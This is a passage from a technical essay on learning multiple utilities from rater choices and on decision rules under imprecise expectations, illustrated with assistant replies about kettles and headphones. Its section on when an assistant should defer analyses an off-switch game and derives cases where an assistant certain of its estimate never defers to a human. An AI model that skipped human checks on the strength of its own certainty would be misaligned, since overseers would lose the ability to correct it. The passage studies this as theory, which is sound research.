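The next ingredient is the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices for given utilities. If the person never makes mistakes, it is 1 when the utilities reproduce every choice and 0 otherwise. To allow for mistakes, suppose the person perceives each utility with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Option $o$ then seems better than option $v$ on utility $i$ with probability

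$$q_i(o,v)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\nu_i(o)-\nu_i(v)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Writing $R$ for the dropped options, the likelihood of one choice under the first mechanism is

$$\prod_{\{o,v\}\subseteq C}\Big(1-\prod_i q_i(o,v)-\prod_i q_i(v,o)\Big)\ \prod_{v\in R}\Big(1-\prod_{o\in C}\big(1-\prod_i q_i(o,v)\big)\Big)$$

The first factor covers each pair of kept options and requires that neither beats the other on every utility. The second requires that, for each dropped option, at least one kept option beats it on every utility. With $\sigma=1$, the person in the example has a 77% probability of keeping only 6.8 from the menu of 2.8 and 6.8, and a 22% probability of keeping both. From the menu of 5.2 and 6.8, the person has a 60% probability of keeping both and a 40% probability of keeping only 5.2, because 6.8's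 small lead on the first utility is easy to miss.

For the second mechanism, the last factor instead requires that no dropped option is best on any utility. Benavoli and Azzimonti give an example of two choices that only the second mechanism can explain without mistakes. With some noise, the joint likelihood of these choices is 0.71 under the second mechanism and 0.35 under the first. As the noise shrinks to zero, these likelihoods approach 1 and 0.

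Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into a posterior, which describes how plausible each set of utilities is given the observed choices. The posterior has no exact formula, so the learner uses variational inference, which searches for a normal distribution close to it. To predict a choice from a new menu, the learner draws many sets of utilities from this distribution, calculates the probability of each possible choice under each set, and averages the results.

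Benavoli and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated choices among 60 randomly drawn options. The choices were made with the second mechanism, and the method used the matching likelihood. It recovered both hidden utilities, up to changes of scale that leave every choice the same. When Benavoli and Azzimonti instead fitted the first mechanism's likelihood to choices made with the second, using 200 menus of three options, the learned utilities crossed in the wrong place. A developer who assumes the wrong mechanism may therefore learn the wrong trade-offs.

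### How many utilities the choices reveal

The learner also has to decide how many utilities to use. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, start with one and add more until a leave-one-out score stops improving. The score is the sum, over all menus, of the log probability that the model would give to the observed choice after training on the other menus, so higher is better. The table gives the scores for 50 simulated menus based on two utilities and for a 3D-printing dataset with three (roughness, strength and elongation).

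| Utilities in the model | Simulated menus (true number: 2) | 3D printing (true number: 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −882 | −16,335 |
| 2 | −34 | −186 |
| 3 | −42 | −152 |
| 4 | −50 | −160 |

The method chose the correct number of utilities on all four simulated datasets and on five datasets of real measurements, although on one of the real datasets, three utilities beat two by only 2 points. No people took part. A program compared the measurements and recorded which options to keep, so the evidence shows that a learner can identify two or three utilities when the choices follow the assumed mechanism exactly. A learner can't detect a utility that never affects which options a person keeps, or distinguish two criteria that always rank the options in the same order.

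The very low scores for one utility are also less informative than they seem. With a single utility, the likelihood gives zero probability to keeping two options, because one of them must be better. Any dataset in which raters sometimes keep two options will therefore favour at least two utilities, even if the raters had one utility and sometimes could not tell which option was better.

The time an exact Gaussian process takes grows with the cube of the number of data points, so large datasets need an approximation or a different kind of model. Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier earlier trained a neural network for the same task in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings* (2020), using a loss that penalises violations of the first mechanism. The Gaussian-process method predicted choices significantly better on ten benchmark problems, mainly because the network often failed to find utilities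 that fitted its training choices. This failure is a practical concern for language models, whose reward models are neural networks.

### Incomparable, or too close to tell

A rater with one utility may keep two options because the difference between them is too small to notice. The psychologist Duncan Luce modelled this in 1956 with a threshold $\delta$, the just noticeable difference:

$$C(\{y,z\})=\begin{cases}\{z\} & \text{if } \nu(z)>\nu(y)+\delta\\ \{y\} & \text{if } \nu(y)>\nu(z)+\delta\\ \{y,z\} & \text{if } |\nu(z)-\nu(y)|\le\delta\end{cases}$$

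If the form requires a single answer, the usual model is the noise formula above with one utility, so the rater picks $z$ over $y$ with probability $\Phi\big((\nu(z)-\nu(y))/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$.

Suppose two replies are worth 6.4 and 6, and both $\delta$ and $\sigma$ are 1. A rater who is allowed to keep both will do so, but one who has to pick a single reply chooses the better one only 61% of the time.

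With several utilities, the rater may see the differences between two options clearly and still find them incomparable. In the notation above, this happens if $\nu_1(y)>\nu_1(z)$ and $\nu_2(z)>\nu_2(y)$, however large the gaps are. Choosing the wrong one of two replies worth 6.4 and 6 does little harm, but a developer who treats posting the kettle back and buying a new one as nearly equal could give many users a remedy that is far too slow or far too expensive for them.

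Distinguishing the two explanations takes choices from more than one menu, and four can be enough. Suppose a rater prefers a free return label to paid return postage, and a new kettle delivered today to one delivered tomorrow. The rater keeps both options when comparing the free label with tomorrow's delivery, and again when comparing today's delivery with paid postage. No single utility with a threshold $\delta$ can produce these choices. The utility differences in the two clear preferences add up to more than $2\delta$. The differences in the other two comparisons have the same sum, so at least one of them must exceed $\delta$, and the rater should have kept only one option there. Separate utilities for cost and speed are consistent with all four choices.

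### Forced choices that look like mistakes

When a form doesn't allow raters to keep both options, they have to settle the trade-off somehow. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a rater with two utilities compares weighted averages, $w\nu_1+(1-w)\nu_2$, but can't hold the weight $w$ steady from one comparison to the next. They draw it each time from a beta distribution with mean $t$ and concentration $s$, where a larger $s$ means a steadier weight. For large $s$, the probability that the rater picks $x$ over $y$ is approximately

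$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1+(1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right),\qquad \tau^2=\frac{t(1-t)}{s}$$

where $\Delta_k=\nu_k(x)-\nu_k(y)$. This has the same form as the noise model for a rater who can't distinguish close options, except that the amount of noise depends on the pair.

For example, suppose the average weight on cost is 0.6 and $s$ is 24, so $\tau$ is 0.1. Posting the kettle back leads by 5 points on cost and trails by 5 on speed, so its weighted lead is 1 point. The rater picks it 84% of the time and the new kettle 16%. If one remedy led by 1 point on both criteria, the weighted lead would be the same, but the rater would pick that remedy every time. A learner that assumes one utility would treat the reversals in the first case as mistakes, although the rater perceived both utilities correctly every time.

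The argument depends on the weight varying, because a rater who always gives cost a weight of 0.6 makes consistent choices that a single utility describes fully. Forced choices can also provide information that set-valued choices leave out, since the share of raters' answers on each side reflects the average weight. A rater who keeps both remedies does not indicate whether a point of cost is worth more than a point of speed.

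In their 2023 experiments, Benavoli and colleagues compared the two kinds of data on the five sets of real measurements. Their method, which learned from choices that could keep both options, was 88% to 93% accurate. Three single-utility or pairwise methods learned from the same pairs after a coin flip had settled every conflict, and were 73% to 84% accurate. When a majority of the three measurements settled each conflict instead, these methods were 80% to 93% accurate, and one of them beat the new method on one dataset. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from settling conflicts at random rather than by a consistent rule for trade-offs.

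### When an assistant should defer

The apparent mistakes matter when an assistant has to decide whether to ask before acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this decision as a game in which the assistant tries to maximise the human's utility under uncertainty about what that utility is. The assistant can carry out a proposed action, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either allows the action or switches the assistant off.

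Suppose the assistant thinks its proposal is equally likely to be 2 points better or 1 point worse than doing nothing. Acting immediately is worth 0.5 points on average. Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 1 point, because the human blocks the proposal whenever it is worse. If the human errs 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.7 points and is still the best choice. If the human errs 40% of the time, deferring is worth only 0.4 points, so the assistant should act. If the assistant is certain that the proposal is 2 points better, deferring to a human who sometimes errs only risks losing a good action.

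Benavoli and colleagues prove the corresponding general results for an assistant that learns one utility from the human's choices.

| | Assistant is certain of the utility | Assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on the size of the errors and the uncertainty |

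They also simulated 1,000 utilities and gave the assistant 30 noisy comparisons for each. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the utility never deferred, while assistants that kept a posterior sometimes did.

A human who has to choose between incomparable options belongs in the first row but appears to be in the second. An assistant that is also certain of its estimate will never defer to this human, even though the human would have made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that forms should let people declare options incomparable. If forms allow this and the assistant learns several utilities, no alternative is better than deferring to a human who never errs.

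This guarantee is limited because acting at once could still be better on one utility and worse on another, in which case the assistant can't use the comparison to decide what to do. The model also assumes that the human allows a proposal only if it beats doing nothing on every utility, so the human would block many reasonable compromises. The assistant must know how the human's errors are distributed, and consulting the human must not reduce utility. If each message does reduce it, an assistant that is certain of the utility function never defers, even to a human who never errs.

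Forced choices also do the most harm when the assistant is certain of its estimate. An uncertain assistant may still defer to someone who appears to make mistakes, as in the example with a 20% error rate. Tracking uncertainty is therefore more urgent than improving the forms, though better forms make the estimate of the human's reliability more accurate.

### From several utilities to a lower and an upper value

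Each learned utility gives an option a value, and the smallest and largest of these values can serve as the option's lower and upper values. If the utilities are scores under different facts, the option's expected utility lies within this range whatever the probabilities of the facts. The original kettle example has one utility for a valid guarantee and one for an expired one. The range is 4 to 8 for sending the kettle back and 5 to 7 for buying a spare part. If the utilities are criteria such as cost and speed, the range contains every weighted average of them.

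However, choices don't fix the scale of each utility. If the rater makes no mistakes, replacing any utility with an increasing function of it doesn't change the choices. Squaring the scores for an expired guarantee changes sending the kettle back from 4 to 16 and the spare part from 7 to 49, so the ranges become 8 to 16 and 5 to 49. The spare part originally had the higher minimum, and now sending the kettle back does, although both sets of utilities fit the rater's choices equally well. The noise model does give each utility a unit, because it measures differences relative to the rater's errors. But a rater may be better at judging cost than speed, so a unit of one may not be worth as much as a unit of the other.

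A developer can fix the scales by asking the rater to score a few reference answers from 0 to 10 under each fact or criterion. If an answer ranks between references scored 4 and 6 on cost, and between references scored 7 and 8 on speed, its range across both criteria is 4 to 8. More references would narrow this range.

As with the reward set, ranges alone leave out how the options compare, so the developer should keep the separate utilities too. If a free return label scores 9 on cost and 5 on speed, and paid postage scores 8 and 4, their ranges are 5 to 9 and 4 to 8. These ranges overlap widely, even though the free label is better on both criteria.

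### The case for one utility with ties

Learning several utilities takes more data and computation than learning one, and many raters who keep two answers may find them about equally good. A reward model with one utility can learn from such ties. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) replace the usual binary label with a number $Z$ from 0 to 1, where 1 means the first answer is better and 0.5 means a tie. The loss is $Z$ times the usual Bradley–Terry loss for a choice of the first answer, plus $1-Z$ times the loss for a choice of the second. For a tie, it is 0.69 if the answers have equal scores and 1.13 if one leads by 2 points, so training pulls the scores together. The theory requires only that the labels average out to the share of people who prefer the first answer. Under this condition, finer labels make the model less likely to fit random noise.

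The researchers trained two small language models as reward models on about 80,000 comparisons. A much larger reward model supplied the probability that each answer was better, and the researchers drew labels with two, three or five levels from these probabilities. The table gives the small models' accuracy on a separate benchmark, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
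|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Better, tied or worse | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

A second experiment held the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. On data like the training set, making a quarter of the comparisons ties raised accuracy from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma. On the separate benchmark, mixtures of ties and clear preferences gave uneven results. Llama scored 75% to 77%, compared with 77% without ties, and Gemma scored 82% to 85%, compared with 83% without ties. Both models failed when trained only on ties, because giving every answer the same score fits such data perfectly.

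These gains suggest that allowing ties, which requires almost no change to existing methods, may be enough for many purposes. But the larger reward model gave each answer a single score, so none of the simulated ties came from incomparable answers. The experiment shows that allowing ties helps when one utility is correct, and it could not have shown a benefit from learning two utilities.

When raters use "tie" to mean "I can't compare these", the same loss gives the model contradictory targets. In the example with four delivery and return options, the free label would have to score the same as tomorrow's delivery, and paid postage the same as today's delivery. Because today's delivery must score higher than tomorrow's, paid postage would then have to score higher than the free label, even though the rater prefers the free label. Training would produce compromise scores that misrepresent at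 least one of the four judgements.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that such cases are real and that a single utility is at best an approximation. They cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. For such choices, they recommend utilities with several components or with interval values. But they consider ordinary reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. Choosing a remedy for a broken kettle may well be such a task. A developer could check this with a small pilot study that includes sets of four options like the one above. If raters almost never produce the pattern that rules out a single utility, a tie button is probably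 enough.

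## Rules for choosing with lower and upper expectations

Knowing each option's lower and upper expectations often doesn't settle which one to pick. In the headphones example, reply A recommends a new cable and has an expected score between 4.8 and 5.8. Reply B recommends returning the headphones to the shop and has an expected score between 4.6 and 8.4. Reply C, a referral to the manufacturer's website, has one between 3 and 4. All the main decision rules eliminate C, but they give different results for A and B.

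### Rules that pick a winner

Maximin picks the option with the highest lower expectation, $\max_f \underline{E}(f)$, which is A by 4.8 to 4.6. Maximax picks the one with the highest upper expectation, $\max_f \overline{E}(f)$, which is B. The Hurwicz criterion, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, averages the two using a pessimism index $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$H_\alpha(f)=\alpha\,\underline{E}(f)+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{E}(f)$$

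This gives 5.8 − $\alpha$ for A and 8.4 − 3.8$\alpha$ for B, so B wins unless $\alpha$ exceeds 13/14, or about 0.93.

The pignistic rule, which Smets defended, divides the mass of each set $S$ equally among its members and then takes the ordinary expected utility:

$$\mathrm{Pig}(f)=\sum_{S}\mu_f(S)\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}u(c)$$

The pignistic rule spreads the mass evenly over a range of scores, which gives the range's midpoint, so A is worth 5.3, B 6.5 and C 3.5, the same as under the Hurwicz criterion with $\alpha=0.5$. The two rules differ when the outcomes are unevenly spaced. For example, sending back a kettle with an expired guarantee could be worth 4, 5 or 8. The pignistic rule averages all three to get 5.67, while the Hurwicz criterion with the same $\alpha$ averages only the 4 and the 8 to get 6.

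Minimax regret compares options with one another. Let $\theta$ stand for one complete way of filling in what the information leaves open. For the headphones, $\theta$ selects one score from every range, and for a credal set it selects one distribution. The largest regret of an option is

$$R(f)=\max_\theta\Big(\max_g E_\theta(g)-E_\theta(f)\Big)$$

and the rule picks the option for which this is smallest. Reply A does worst if it deserves its lowest scores and B its highest, so its largest regret is 8.4 − 4.8 = 3.6. For B it is 5.8 − 4.6 = 1.2, and for C it is 8.4 − 3 = 5.4. The rule picks B.

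This arithmetic lets each score vary independently within its interval, which can overstate regret. If the rater is unsure only about how strictly to grade, all the scores rise and fall together. B then trails A by 0.2 points at the strict end and leads by 2.6 at the lenient end, so the largest regret is 0.2 points for choosing B and 2.6 for choosing A.

### Rules that can keep several options

Other rules only reject options that are clearly worse. Interval dominance rejects $f$ if the lower expectation of some option $g$ exceeds the upper expectation of $f$:

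$$\underline{E}(g)>\overline{E}(f)$$

Maximality rejects $f$ if some option $g$ is better under every $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\big(E_\theta(g)-E_\theta(f)\big)>0$$

E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi proposed, keeps $f$ only if there is at least one $\theta$ under which it is best or joint best:

$$E_\theta(f)\ge E_\theta(g)\ \text{ for every } g$$

All three keep A and B and reject C, whose upper expectation is 0.8 points below A's lower expectation.

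Interval dominance and maximality always agree when the scores vary independently. They can differ when the same facts affect several options, as in Denœux's example of four stocks. The stocks' ranges overlap, so interval dominance keeps all four. Maximality rejects the third and fourth because, whatever the probabilities, the second is better than the third by at least 5.1 points and better than the fourth by at least 0.4. Maximality keeps the first stock because the evidence allows a 60% chance of the first economic scenario and a 40% chance of the third. With those probabilities, the first stock is worth 31.4 and the second 30.2.

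E-admissibility can be stricter than maximality. Suppose the kettle's guarantee is between 40% and 80% likely to be valid, and a third answer, visiting a local repairer, is worth 5.8 either way. Sending the kettle back beats the repairer only if the probability is above 45%, and buying a spare part beats it only if the probability is below 60%. Maximality keeps the repairer because neither option beats it across the whole range. E-admissibility rejects it because, at each probability in the range, at least one of the two options is better.

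The rules also differ in how much computation they require. With 1,000 candidate answers, interval dominance needs 2,000 expectations, while a full check for maximality needs 999,000. E-admissibility requires solving an optimisation problem for each answer. A developer can first use interval dominance to discard clearly worse answers, then apply either of the other two rules to the rest.

### Axioms for complete ignorance

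Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed four axioms for choosing when nothing is known about which state is true. First, removing options from a menu must not change the choice among the remaining options, as long as at least one chosen option is still there. Second, renaming states or options must not change the choice. Third, if every option has the same outcome in two states, merging those states must not change the choice. Fourth, an option at least as good as a chosen one in every state must also be chosen, and an option no better than a rejected one in any state must also be rejected.

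Minimax regret violates the first axiom. Suppose the assistant also considers reply D, which tells the headphones user to threaten legal action and could be worth anything from 0 to 10. The largest regret is now 10 − 4.8 = 5.2 for A and 10 − 4.6 = 5.4 for B, so the rule switches from B to A. It does not pick D, whose largest regret is 8.4. This is a practical problem for language models because the candidates they generate vary between runs.

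Equal weighting breaks the third axiom, which is why splitting a scenario by whether there is life on Mars changed which of Denœux's four stocks was best. An investor who then learned that Mars is lifeless would switch back to the original stock, even though life on Mars affects none of the payoffs.

The pignistic rule has this problem too. Smets replied that the decision-maker should fix the list of possibilities before betting, but there may be no natural list. Wilson showed that the lower and upper expectations are the smallest and largest values the pignistic rule can give as the list becomes more detailed. Choosing a list can therefore have much the same effect as choosing a pessimism index.

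Arrow and Hurwicz proved that, under some regularity conditions, a rule that satisfies all four axioms can depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. For example, if one option scores 0 in the first state and 10 in the second, and another scores 10 and 0, renaming the states turns one into the other, so they must be equally good. Splitting the second state into two identical copies changes the scores to (0, 10, 10) and (10, 0, 0), and by the third axiom the options are still equally good. An option with scores (10, 5, 0) is at least as good as (10, 0, 0) and no better than (10, 10, 0), which is (0, 10, 10) with the states renamed. It must therefore be as good as both, so the middle score has no effect.

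Maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz criterion all pass this test. However, the axioms apply only to complete ignorance, so they don't apply to the headphones example, where the developer knows how likely each guarantee state is.

### Axioms for maximin and the Hurwicz criterion

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the best-known axiomatic case for maximin in 1989. They kept the requirement that a person can rank any two options but weakened the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that mixing each of two options with a third, in the same proportions, never changes which is better. They require this only when the third option has a certain outcome.

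They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. For example, someone who knows nothing about a guarantee may be indifferent between a ticket that pays 10 if the guarantee is valid and one that pays 10 if it has expired. Half of each ticket pays 5 for certain, which a cautious person may well prefer. Anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if maximising the lower expectation over some set of distributions. The theorem derives this set from the person's choices, so the set need not contain every distribution that the evidence allows.

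Jean-Yves Jaffray's case for a Hurwicz-style rule starts from mass functions. As Denœux explains, Jaffray applies the usual axioms of expected utility, including full independence, to mass functions instead of probability distributions. The value of an option is then an average of the values $U(S)$ of its sets of outcomes, weighted by their masses. Jaffray adds a dominance axiom, which says that one set is at least as good as another if its worst and best members are both at least as good as the other's. It follows that $U(S)$ depends only on the worst outcome $\underline{c}$ and the best outcome $\overline{c}$:

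$$U(S)=\alpha(\underline{c},\overline{c})\,u(\underline{c})+\big(1-\alpha(\underline{c},\overline{c})\big)\,u(\overline{c})$$

A developer can measure a rater's index by asking which gamble is as good as a given range. If the rater thinks a reply worth "somewhere from 0 to 10" is as good as a 30% chance of 10 and a 70% chance of 0, the index for that range is 0.7. Paolo Ghirardato derived a similar formula directly for actions that give a set of possible outcomes in each state.

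Jaffray's axioms allow the index to differ between ranges. The ordinary Hurwicz criterion is the special case where it is constant. With a constant index of 0.5, reply B is worth 6.5 and reply A is worth 5.3. A developer who is especially worried about very bad advice could raise the index to 1 for any range that extends below 3. B's value then falls to 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.85, and A ranks higher than B.

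The two sets of axioms can conflict. Someone with a constant index of 0.3 values each guarantee ticket at 7 but the mixture at 5, which violates uncertainty aversion. Denœux and Shenoy relax a different requirement, that a person can rank every pair of options. They suggest measuring attitudes with a range of pessimism indices. Under the Hurwicz formula, a developer whose index is known only to lie between 0.9 and 1 cannot rank A and B.

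### How much the worst case should count

Maximin considers only the worst case, which is the usual objection to it. It would still pick A if B's highest scores were 10 in every guarantee state. However, the worst case here is an average, so B's lowest possible score, 0, counts only for the 20% of users whose guarantee expired earlier. An agent trained on maximin also gains nothing by hiding results from raters.

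A's lead over B is only 0.2 points, and rounding could reverse it. If the rater rounded B's score with a valid guarantee from 8.45 down to 8, B's lower expectation before rounding was 4.825, which is higher than A's 4.8. The rejection of C is much more reliable, because A never scores below 4 and C never scores above 4. A would therefore remain at least as good as C if the developer rescaled the scores in any way that preserved their order.

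Maximin can also favour ignorance. A puzzle by Roger White, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can be adapted to show this. Someone writes an unfamiliar statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, then paints over the heads and tails markings. Before the toss, the probability of heads is one half. If the statement lands face up, the coin has landed heads only if the statement is true, so the probability of heads could now be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if the negation lands face up.

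Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 4 points and a ticket worth 10 points if a coin lands heads. Before looking at the coin, it values the ticket at 5 and takes it. After looking, it gives the ticket a lower expectation of 0 and takes the certain 4. A maximin agent that foresees this would give up as much as 1 point to avoid looking. An assistant that applies maximin one step at a time may therefore avoid asking a useful question.

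### One dissenting case

Critics of maximality object that it permits too much. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) argues that maximality is in tension with many rankings of charitable priorities, because an action's indirect effects are so important and so hard to predict. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) objects that one outlier can prevent an otherwise clear choice. If an action would gain between −0.001 and 1,000,000 points compared with doing nothing, maximality allows both acting and doing nothing. Raising the lower end to 0.001 makes the action the only permissible choice, although the case for it has barely changed. Similarly, if reply C's upper expectation rose from 4 to 4.9, maximality would permit C, even though nearly all of its range lies below A's.

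One response is that the set of distributions doesn't show which members are more plausible, so it gives no basis for treating a member that conflicts with the others as an outlier. Vinding replies that the set's boundary is usually vague, and that people who can tell plausible distributions from implausible ones can probably make finer distinctions too. This reply is persuasive for ratings, because raters round their scores and differ in how they interpret "lowest".

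Vinding suggests measuring how strongly the evidence favours an option. One possible measure is the difference between the midpoints of two ranges, divided by the sum of their half-widths. For B against A, this is (6.5 − 5.3)/(1.9 + 0.5) = 0.5. A value above 1 means the ranges do not overlap.

This measure has a serious flaw, which Vinding illustrates with two options and four possible distributions. The last two rows add the same background event, which happens whichever option the decision-maker picks.

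| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| Second option | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| First option with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| Second option with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

The midpoint measure ranks the first option higher before the addition and the second one higher after it. Maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz criterion reverse in the same way because they also use only the ends of each range. Maximality and minimax regret depend on differences between options, which the background event does not change. Rules that use only the ends are therefore risky for a developer who scores whole conversations, since parts of the conversation that the reply can't affect could change which reply ranks highest.

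In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni defends maximality because it handles everyday goals well. For example, no plausible distribution makes wandering blindly into the road safer than using the pavement. Vinding doubts that even this comparison would hold under every distribution if the set included every strange possibility. For an assistant, how many replies maximality rules out depends largely on how the developer constructs the set. It can rule out many if the developer sets ranges for a few guarantee states, but it may rule out none if the set includes every conceivable effect of a reply.

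### Losses over a sequence of choices

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person must have precise probabilities. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is between 10% and 80%. A first bet loses 10 dollars if it rains and wins 15 otherwise, so its expected value is between −5 and 12.50 dollars. A second bet, offered immediately afterwards, wins 15 dollars if it rains and loses 10 otherwise, so it has an expected value between −7.50 and 10 dollars. Maximality permits refusing each bet, but someone who refuses both gives up the certain gain of 5 dollars from accepting both.

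Elga originally claimed that many rules for imprecise probabilities, including maximin, had this problem, but withdrew the claim about maximin in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A maximin agent that knows both bets are coming can predict that it will accept the second if it has accepted the first, because the two together guarantee 5 dollars. It also predicts that it will refuse the second if it refuses the first. It therefore accepts both.

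Maximality avoids the loss if the agent applies it to complete plans. "Accept both" is 5 dollars better than "refuse both" under every distribution, so the rule rejects "refuse both". The agent then has to follow its plan, or at least remember its earlier choices. Remembering earlier choices also helps with trades. An assistant that finds a new kettle incomparable with both free and paid return postage might swap free postage for the new kettle, and then the new kettle for paid postage. It can avoid this by refusing any swap that leaves it with something worse than an option it had before.

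The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele object that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods are comparable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets.

### Whether the gap carries information

Precise Bayesians hold that a rational person's beliefs form a single probability distribution. On this view, a gap between a lower and an upper expectation shows only that someone has not finished thinking. The standard counterexample compares a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses with one that nobody has tossed. A precise Bayesian may give both a 50% chance of heads, even though there is far more evidence about the first coin.

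Precise Bayesians reply that the difference appears in how the probabilities respond to new evidence. If someone starts by treating every bias as equally likely, a head on the next toss raises the probability of heads from 50% to 50.5% for the first coin and from 50% to 67% for the second. So a single distribution can reflect how much evidence there is, but it does not justify many people's preference for a bet on the first coin over the same bet on the second.

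Elga also objects to choosing by the midpoint of a probability interval. Suppose a stranger has pulled toothpaste, a jellyfish and more toothpaste out of a bag, and the chance that the next item is toothpaste is between 10% and 80%. A midpoint rule would price a bet that pays 100 dollars on toothpaste at exactly 45 dollars. If the evidence is too weak to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could support that price. The objection also applies to the Hurwicz criterion if its index is meant to follow from the evidence, but not if the index expresses the developer's own caution.

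DiGiovanni considers another argument for precision, that skilled forecasters do better than chance when they give exact probabilities. This shows that their judgements contain information, but not that every additional decimal place adds more. It also provides little evidence about questions very different from those on which the forecasters have a track record.

Imprecision can also prevent learning. Someone who starts with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis can't narrow that range by ordinary updating on inconclusive evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. So a developer who wants a system to learn from further ratings has to start with some limits on what is plausible.

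The dispute affects the choice between A and B more than the choice of C, because any precise set of scores within the ranges makes A or B better than C. A precise Bayesian has to commit to one such set, and the developer still has to ask whether anything supports that commitment.

### Asking, deferring and randomising

When several options remain, the system can ask for the missing fact. In the kettle example, the best option is worth 8 if the guarantee is valid and 7 if it has expired. If the chance of a valid guarantee is $p$, asking first is worth 7 + $p$ minus a penalty for bothering the user. Sending the kettle back immediately is worth 4 + 4$p$, and the spare part is worth 7 − 2$p$. If the penalty is below 0.6 points, asking is better than both for every $p$ between 0.4 and 0.8, so maximality leaves asking as the only option. A precise Bayesian who puts the probability at 60% would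 ask at any penalty below 1.2 points, so the two approaches agree when the penalty is below 0.6.

Asking the headphones user about the guarantee helps less, because some of the ranges would still overlap. The assistant could ask, then recommend returning the headphones if the guarantee is valid and buying a cable if it isn't. If asking takes half a point off the score, this plan is worth between 5.8 and 6.8 and is at least half a point better than reply A. It could be anywhere from 2.1 points worse to 1.7 points better than reply B.

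The assistant can also defer to a person who knows more, such as an employee of the shop. Regret limits the possible gain from deferring. Someone who knew the correct scores in each guarantee state, but not this user's guarantee, could improve on reply B by at most 1.2 points on average. Someone who also knew the guarantee could improve on it by up to 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.2 points. If making a referral would lose more than 2.2 points, the assistant should give reply B directly.

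A third possibility is to randomise. In the kettle example, an assistant that recommends sending the kettle back one third of the time and buying a spare part otherwise earns 6 points on average, whether or not the guarantee is valid. This is better than the local repairer's 5.8, although neither answer alone always beats the repairer. For the headphones, giving reply B three quarters of the time and reply A otherwise reduces the largest regret from 1.2 to 0.9. Randomising does not help a maximin assistant here, since no mixture of the two replies has a lower expectation above A's 4.8. These calculations assume that the unknown facts do not depend on the random draw.

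Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, uses such mixtures to argue against options that are best under no distribution. Under standard assumptions, for any such option, some mixture of the others is better under every distribution. Jesse Clifton, a judge of the essay competition that Thornley won, objects that the preference for a mixture disappears once the coin has landed. In the kettle example, the assistant would then be left with one of two answers, neither of which it prefers to the repairer. In Aldred and Tremlett (2026), *Results*, Clifton adds that being best under one distribution is weak support for an option, since it may be terrible under another. Thornley recommends using mixtures only to eliminate options, then choosing one that is uniquely best under some distribution.

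If asking is too burdensome and nobody is available to take over, the system still has to pick a reply. DiGiovanni suggests choosing among the remaining replies using considerations that the expected values leave out. For the headphones, a developer could have the assistant prefer the reply that is easier to undo. A user who posts the headphones back may be without them for weeks, while one who buys a cable can usually return it.

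## Planning and learning over many steps

An assistant that handles a repair from start to finish makes a series of decisions, and each one affects its later options. The rules for choosing a single answer still apply, but the assistant must compare whole policies, which is much harder under some rules than under others.

### Decision processes with a set of rewards

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. It lists the situations that can arise, called states, and the actions available in each. $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for doing so. A reward after $t$ steps counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1.

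The visit frequency $f(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with the same discounting. The policy's value is then

$$V=\sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

The visit frequencies depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the rewards, so the value is linear in the reward. If the developer has a set of reward functions instead of one, each gives the policy a different value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this linearity to prove that, if the set is closed and bounded, an optimal maximin policy doesn't need to depend on earlier states and actions.

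Suppose each reward lies in its own interval, from $l(s,a)$ to $h(s,a)$, and every combination of rewards is possible. Visit frequencies are never negative, so lowering a reward can never raise a policy's value. Every policy therefore does worst when all the rewards are at their lower ends:

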